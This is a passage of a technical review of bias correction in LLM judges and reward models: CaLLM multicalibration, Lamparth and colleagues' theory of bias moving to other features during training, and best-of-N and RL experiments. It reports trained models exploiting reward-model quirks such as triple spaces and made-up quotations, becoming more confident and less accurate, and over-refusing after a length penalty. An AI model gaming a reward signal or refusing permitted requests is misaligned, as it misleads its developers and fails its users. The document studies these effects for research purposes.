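bias_g ≤ max over I of [ατ_h + P(I)(λφ + ψχ)] / P(g = 1 and I).

P(I) is the share of comparisons in the confidence band. The function h is a stand-in for the group that the algorithm can build from the representation, and τ_h plays the same role for h as τ_g did for g. The other four terms measure what is missing:

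- λ is the part of the judge's error that the representation cannot predict.
- φ is the part of group membership that the representation cannot predict.
- ψ is the difference between h and the predictable part of group membership.
- χ is the predictable error that the algorithm's functions cannot reproduce, plus an allowance that shrinks with α.

These terms appear as products, so the representation doesn't have to identify the group. If it captures where the judge makes errors, λ is small and so is λφ, even if the representation doesn't distinguish answers with citations from those without. If it captures neither the errors nor the group, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

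The theorem also requires the recalibrated judge to be multicalibrated over the algorithm's functions on the whole population of comparisons, which a finite set of labels can only approximate. The group also has to be common enough, because the product terms are divided by its share of the comparisons in a band. A share of 2 percent multiplies those terms by 50.

The paper proves that recalibration cannot find a bias that depends on information missing from the representation it uses. Suppose the first answer is the formatted one in half of all comparisons, and people prefer the first answer 70 percent of the time in that half and 30 percent of the time in the other. A judge that always reports 50 percent is perfectly calibrated overall but has a bias of 0.20 in each half. If the representation contains nothing about formatting, no recalibration based on it can find this bias.

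A team that already suspects a bias can add the group label to the representation. Then φ and ψ are both zero, and only the tolerance term remains.

A second theorem gives a condition for recalibration to improve accuracy. Each reversed verdict has a score of twice the distance between its new confidence and 50 percent, and each unchanged verdict has a score of zero. Accuracy rises if the average score over all comparisons exceeds the error that the tolerance permits. For example, if recalibration reverses 10 percent of verdicts, each with a new confidence of 60 percent, the expected gain is two percentage points minus the permitted error.

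### CaLLM's results

CaLLM was tested on five preference datasets with 709 to 73,900 comparisons, using Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The correction was fitted on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest. For each bias, the error measure is the largest cumulative mismatch between the judge's confidence and human choices in any group.

When it was not given the groups, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64 percent for position, 60 percent for verbosity and 46 percent for preference for the judge's own model family. The largest reductions by other methods were 36, 22 and 31 percent, respectively. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and the three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets. On the largest dataset, its verbosity error was 5.6 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the next best method.

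CaLLM has an advantage over several of those rival methods, such as averaging over both orders, because it uses human labels and they don't. CaLLM also did better in all 14 cases than methods that use labels to apply one correction to all comparisons, which is stronger evidence that correcting groups separately helps.

Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points over the uncorrected judge, and from 63 to 69 percent on the largest dataset. Some of this gain may come from learning what that dataset's annotators prefer. The algorithm receives a compressed description of the answers as well as the judge's confidence, so it can act partly as a small reward model trained on human preferences. As with the weights that Cao and colleagues refitted for each dataset, a correction that suits one group of annotators may not suit another.

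Adding the labels for position, length and model family reduced the verbosity error by a further 32 percent on average, and by about half on the largest dataset. With the paper's second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the position error on MT-Bench went from 11.8 to 12.0 percent. That difference is well within the margin of error, but it contradicts the paper's statement that naming the groups always lowers the error.

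### Multicalibration and displaced bias

CaLLM addresses displacement more directly than the other corrections here because it checks many groups together. If lowering the judge's confidence in long answers made it too confident in formatted ones, the algorithm could also correct the systematic error in the formatted group. Subtracting one feature at a time lacks this safeguard. CaLLM's results also provide three columns of a cross-bias table for a single correction, and the median error fell in all three.

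The safeguard covers only biases that the embeddings capture. Adding a label for length halved the remaining error on the largest dataset, so the compressed embeddings had missed much of the relevant pattern even for such an obvious property of a text. They could miss more of a subtler bias, and nobody can add a label for a bias they don't know about. The paper also reports lower errors on groups that weren't specified in advance, but it forms these by randomly partitioning the embeddings, so the test doesn't cover groups the embeddings fail to capture.

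A more direct test would give CaLLM the label for position alone, keep length and formatting out of the representation as far as possible, and measure length and formatting bias before and after. The published version with group labels adds position, length and model family together, so it can't show whether correcting one bias makes another worse.

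## What a fixed test set cannot show: theory, selection and training experiments

All the tests so far run a judge on answers collected before the corrected judge was in use. Once developers use the judge to select answers or train a model, the answers it scores change. Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more common. A judge that looks unbiased on a fixed test set can still push these new answers towards a surface feature.

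Lamparth and colleagues give a theory of this gap that applies to any judge that outputs a numerical score, and they test it in selection and training experiments.

### Why the targeted check passes

Let r be the judge's score and Φ a list of features φ₁ to φₖ, such as length and confidence. The judge's linear reliance on these features is the set of weights that best fits r on the test set:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

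where E is the average over the test answers. This is a multiple regression of the score on all the features together. The single-feature correction subtracts what the target feature i contributes:

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

If the team repeats the regression on r′ with the same answers, feature i gets a weight of exactly zero and every other weight stays the same. This holds for any judge and any dataset, because regressing the subtracted term gᵢφᵢ on the features gives gᵢ for feature i and zero for the rest. Passing this check shows the team did the subtraction correctly. Repeating the regression on fresh answers from the same source would also show whether the estimate was precise, but not what happens on answers of a different kind.

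The estimated weights can depend on the test answers because real scores rarely rise linearly with a feature. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a judge whose score included both length and length squared. When the test answers had the same average length as the starting model's answers, the estimated length weight was 1.0. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the weight was −1.4, so the correction added a bonus for length. The correction lowered the true quality of the trained model's answers by 0.10 in the first case and raised it by 0.14 in the second, although the judge and the starting model were the same in both cases.

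### How training moves features that nobody targeted

In the usual form of training, the model's average score should rise without the model moving too far from where it started. The objective is

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where the KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference. The best possible solution has a simple form:

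new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1 and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5.

Suppose the features of the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the judge's score is a weighted sum of the features with weights w. Multiplying this distribution by the exponential factor gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and a new mean:

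mean feature values after training = Σw/β.

A feature can therefore move because the judge rewards it or because the judge rewards something correlated with it.

Suppose the judge's score is Q + 0.5L + 0.3C, where Q is quality, L is length and C is how confident the answer sounds. Each has a variance of one, and β is 1. In the starting model, length and confidence correlate at −0.4 because longer answers contain more hedging, and quality is independent of both. Training against the original judge moves mean confidence to 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the team first subtracts 0.5L from the score, training moves it to 0.3, so removing the length bias raises mean confidence by 0.2. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, mean confidence would be 0.3 with either score.

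The judge's weight on confidence stays at 0.3, so a cross-bias table made from a fixed test set would show no change. The length bonus had kept confidence down by favouring long, hedged answers. This resembles the earlier case in which a clean length correction uncovered a formatting bias, but here the uncovered bias changes how a model writes.

After the correction, mean length settles at −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, slightly below the starting model's, even though the judge no longer gives length any weight. A team that measured only the length of the new answers might think it had overcorrected.

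### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two models, one trained against the original judge and the other against the corrected judge. They check how true reward (the real quality of the answers) changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes too.

| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature moves | At least one other spurious feature moves |
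|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These labels describe the trained model's answers, whereas displaced bias and overcorrection have so far described the judge's preferences. The two can differ, as in the example above, where the answers become more confident although none of the judge's preferences has grown.

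The definition of substitution is also broader than its name suggests, because it counts movement in either direction. A length correction that happened to make answers less flattering would fall in the right-hand column. A rise doesn't always mean that the model has started to exploit something, either. If the judge in the example gave confidence no weight, the original length bonus would push mean confidence down to −0.2, and the correction would bring it back to zero, the starting model's level. This would still count as movement in the table. It therefore helps to report the starting model's averages next to those of the two trained models.

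Two trained models will always differ slightly, so in practice Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it falls within its margin of error. Because they test several features without adjusting for multiple tests, they will sometimes count a chance difference as a real change. They accept these false alarms to miss fewer real changes.

### What no fixed test set can settle

The central result is an impossibility theorem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can lead to successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection when the test answers, judge, true reward and β are also the same and only the starting model differs. Any score computed from the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the test set includes the true reward of every answer.

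In the Gaussian example, the team subtracts 0.5L from the same judge's score each time, but the four starting models have different correlations between features.

| Starting model | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in mean confidence | Change in mean quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | Successful mitigation |
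| B | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.15 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.20 | −0.15 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | Overcorrection |

In model D, longer answers tend to be better, so the judge's length bonus had been improving quality by accident. Removing the bonus lowers quality, even though the corrected judge has no remaining length bias. A fixed test set cannot show this because its answers came from another source, where length and quality may be correlated differently.

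This existence result shows that a good score on a fixed test set can't guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show how often a good score accompanies a bad outcome. Starting models do seem to differ in how the length of their answers relates to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that did not, after accounting for the model and the post. In the raw averages, however, the endorsing answers were shorter for only six of the eight models. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery in some models and discourage it in others.

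The evidence for this link is weaker when the models give a separate verdict on who was at fault, because siding with the person then shows no reliable association with length. An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues described a link that reversed direction when human and LLM judges disagreed, but the current version no longer makes that claim.

In practice, scores on fixed test sets partly predict the results of training. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a model against each. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. A team can use such a benchmark to discard poor judges, but reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

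Benchmarks that count only correct rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings the same, but it affects training as much as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Corrections often change this scale. For example, one correction shrank the Skywork reward model's score gaps to about a quarter of their original size. If that change were a pure rescaling, training with the same β would behave as if the penalty were about four times as strong.

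The impossibility theorem has an exception when the test answers come from the starting model. The team can then weight each answer by e^(score/β), so that the sample represents the trained model's answers, and estimate how the features will move. This works well only for mild training. For starting model C and the original judge, 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 220 ordinary ones when β is 1, but only about as informative as two when β is 0.5, because nearly all the weight then falls on a few extreme answers.

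Lamparth and colleagues also prove a sufficiency theorem. A team can always tell the outcomes apart if it has answers from the models optimised before and after the correction, knows their true reward and has a list of spurious features. This is close to true by definition, since the outcomes depend only on those quantities. The theorem is still useful for deciding what to measure, but its conditions are hard to meet. True reward is rarely known outside tasks with checkable answers, and another LLM judge may share the biases under test. The list of features will be incomplete, so a team can conclude at most that no bias moved to a feature it measured. The comparison also uses averages, so mean confidence might not change if half the answers became much more confident and half much less.

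The theory also has a gap for features that are only partly relevant to quality. If length carries some information of its own about quality, it isn't spurious under the theory, so a shift towards it doesn't count as substitution, even if most of the extra length is padding.

### Best-of-N tests of two length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections to see whether the gap occurs in practice. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length over a whole set of answers and subtracts it from each score. The second, the probe from *One Bias After Another*, removes a length direction from the reward model's activations.

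A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected their highest-scoring answer before and after correction. The test covered 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K, none of which the team had used to fit the corrections.

The calibration worked by its own measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled over all AlpacaEval answers, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among the 64 answers to each prompt, and its average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

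For example, suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score for each unit of length among answers to the same prompt. Prompts that call for longer answers also tend to get higher scores, by 0.5 per unit of average length. If half the variation in length is within prompts and half is between them, the pooled slope is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 per unit of length from each score makes the pooled slope zero but leaves a slope of −0.2 within each prompt, so the judge now penalises long answers twice as strongly as it used to favour them.

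The table gives within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. The length-adjusted win rates compare answers chosen by the corrected reward model with those chosen by the original, so 50 percent means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
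| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

After calibration, three of the four newer models had a stronger within-prompt correlation than before. The largest was Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's, which went from +0.088 to −0.228. The best of 64 scores lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so if scores and lengths are roughly normal, this model's top-scoring answers went from about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to about 0.5 shorter.

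On GSM8K, the calibration had the opposite effect. All four newer models favoured longer answers after calibration. Their correlations with length were 0.074 to 0.146, compared with at most 0.030 in absolute value before. AllenAI's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent, while the other models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The probes did better, reducing the size of the within-prompt correlation for all five models on AlpacaEval without reversing its sign. Four of the five win rates rose above 50 percent. On GSM8K, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, and the newer models' accuracy barely changed. The probes may have done better partly because the probe's direction comes from long and short answers to the same prompt, and best-of-N selection also chooses among answers to the same prompt. The calibration ran at its default strength for every reward model,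 and tuning might have helped it. Fein and Lamparth also led the work on the probes, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Even the within-prompt correlation predicts the win rate poorly. The probe brought the AllenAI model's correlation close to zero, but its win rate fell to 46.2 percent, the worst in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest new length penalty after calibration, yet its win rate rose slightly. Some of this mismatch may arise because the win rate still responds to length after adjustment. The probe may also have removed something useful from the AllenAI model along with its length penalty. The experiment didn't measure any other surface feature, so it can't show whether the losses came from overcorrection or from a shift towards another feature.

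This experiment is also weaker evidence for the impossibility theorem than it first appears. The within-prompt correlations come from all 64 candidates, before any selection, so a fixed test set with several answers to each prompt from the starting model would have shown the same problem. The pooled correlation was the wrong statistic for this use, and a team can avoid that mistake without running any selection. Lamparth and colleagues describe a version of their correction that avoids it by measuring the score and features relative to each prompt's average. In the calculation above, this version would subtract 0.1L and leave no slope within prompts.

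### A length penalty in training

The clearest case of substitution comes from a reinforcement learning experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the table above. The model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens for each prompt, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for that prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times, for 600 steps.

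| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
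| Right answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The predictor score is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The heaviest penalty shortened answers, as intended, without lowering the multiple-choice score. But accuracy on open factual questions fell by 15 points, and the model became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. A team that checked only answer length and the multiple-choice score would conclude that the correction had worked.

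Lamparth and colleagues explain this as substitution. Reward models tend to prefer confident-sounding answers, and hedges add length, so pressure to be brief gives a model a second incentive to drop them. The first part of this explanation has independent support in *One Bias After Another*, where all five reward models, including this one, preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same answers with a hedge.

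But most of the harm in this experiment is lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 due to the fall in accuracy and 0.04 to the rise in confidence. A preference for confident answers doesn't by itself explain why the model got more facts wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the penalised model refused more often. They suggest confirming their explanation by testing whether the reward model's scores rise with stated confidence on the new answers, but they did not run this test.

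The measurements also don't fully match the theory, which compares features on the same kind of prompts as in training. The team measured length on such prompts, but measured confidence by asking the model to state a probability alongside its answers to trivia questions. Sounding sure in ordinary answers is related to stating a high probability, but one could change without the other.

The size of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened answers only slightly, from 192 to 204 tokens. With the lighter penalty, answers ended at 188 tokens, close to the starting length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear harm appeared only when the heavier penalty pushed answers well below their original length. That penalty did more than cancel a length bias, so the harm could come from its excessive strength as well as from substitution.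 Lamparth and colleagues think the lighter penalty had an intermediate effect that four runs were too few to detect. This is also plausible, because most of its results lie between those for no penalty and those for the heavier one.

The accuracy of 0.41 has a 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give about ±0.03, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the four training runs. Lamparth and colleagues used only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so the size of the effect in other setups is unknown.

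Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied a similar penalty to three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found a different problem. Late in training, the models' win rate still fell, and they refused too many requests. The evidence is qualitative and lacks a comparison with unpenalised models, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the refusals.

The feature that training exploits instead may be hard to guess. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched the reward model from this experiment for unusual preferences. They found ten attributes that it rewarded and a strong LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Few teams would think to check for triple spaces, though a trained model won't necessarily learn to exploit any of these attributes.

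### What published corrections report, and what to check

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that its method worked. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only in their own best-of-N tests. Another 12 reported better results after optimisation but didn't measure how a stated list of other spurious features changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the optimised answers.

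The 12 papers with better results have some evidence that their corrections helped. These corrections may have worked without making the answers more flattering or more confident, but the survey shows that a reader can't tell whether they did.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend checks that would fill this gap:

- Optimise answers against the judge before and after the correction, using best-of-N selection or a short training run.
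- Measure true quality in a way that doesn't depend on the judge, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after, since a change of scale alters training.
- Fit the correction on at least two sets of test answers, for example one with human labels and one with labels from an LLM judge, and see whether the outcome changes.
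- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction.

Best-of-N selection is the starting point that needs the least compute. Sampling 64 answers to each of 500 prompts gives 32,000 answers per starting model, and both versions of the judge can score the same answers. A short training run takes more compute but, unlike best-of-N selection, can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write.

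The last check can't always separate the two causes of overcorrection. A weaker correction should help if the original was too large, but not if the judge's preference was partly legitimate. But in the Gaussian example with starting model D, no weaker correction helps even though length has no value of its own, because the loss of quality is proportional to the size of the correction. The team would need to look at the starting model's correlations to distinguish this case from a partly legitimate preference.

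These checks are still needed when several features are corrected at once. A regression on the test set will show zero weight for every corrected feature, for the same reason as before, and training can still move the answers towards a feature that wasn't corrected.

### When the judge only labels a fixed dataset

Many judges are used only outside reinforcement learning, to compare finished models or label pairs of answers for DPO. The problem is smaller in some of these uses.

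A judge that ranks finished models on a benchmark doesn't change their answers, so a fixed test set covers this use if its answers come from the same models and prompts. The test set no longer covers it when developers tune their models to score well on the benchmark, because they are then optimising against the judge.

When a judge labels existing pairs, the team can count how often the chosen answer is longer, more confident or more heavily formatted, before and after the correction. These counts are exact for that dataset, and the team can use them to check whether a length correction made the chosen answers more confident on average. But the team can't tell from the counts what a model will learn from the labels, because training can strengthen a slight tendency or extend it to new prompts. This may have happened with the brand preferences that Parikh traced to GPT-4o.

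DPO has shown this kind of gap for length. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer:

implicit reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability).

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ryan Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with answer length. As Lamparth and colleagues report, the correlation was weak on the preference data but substantial on answers the trained model wrote. Adding a length penalty to training shortened the answers, but length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in implicit reward on the model's own answers in 11 of 12 settings, which the training data alone would not have revealed.

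The theory only partly covers training on corrected labels. The classification of outcomes still applies, since a team can train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels and compare their answers. But the proof of the impossibility theorem assumes that the correction is subtracted from a score, whereas corrected labels change the training data. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold there but don't prove it.

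Some labelling pipelines also involve selection. In the LLM-jp recipe, the judge picks the best and worst of four answers, so a preference that is weak within prompts can become more visible in the pairs. A within-prompt check on all four answers is more useful here than a pooled one. If the team repeats the process with answers from the newly trained model, the judge's earlier verdicts will have helped shape the answers it labels. A test set from the first round then becomes less representative with each round, so the team should measure the features again on the new answers before each round.
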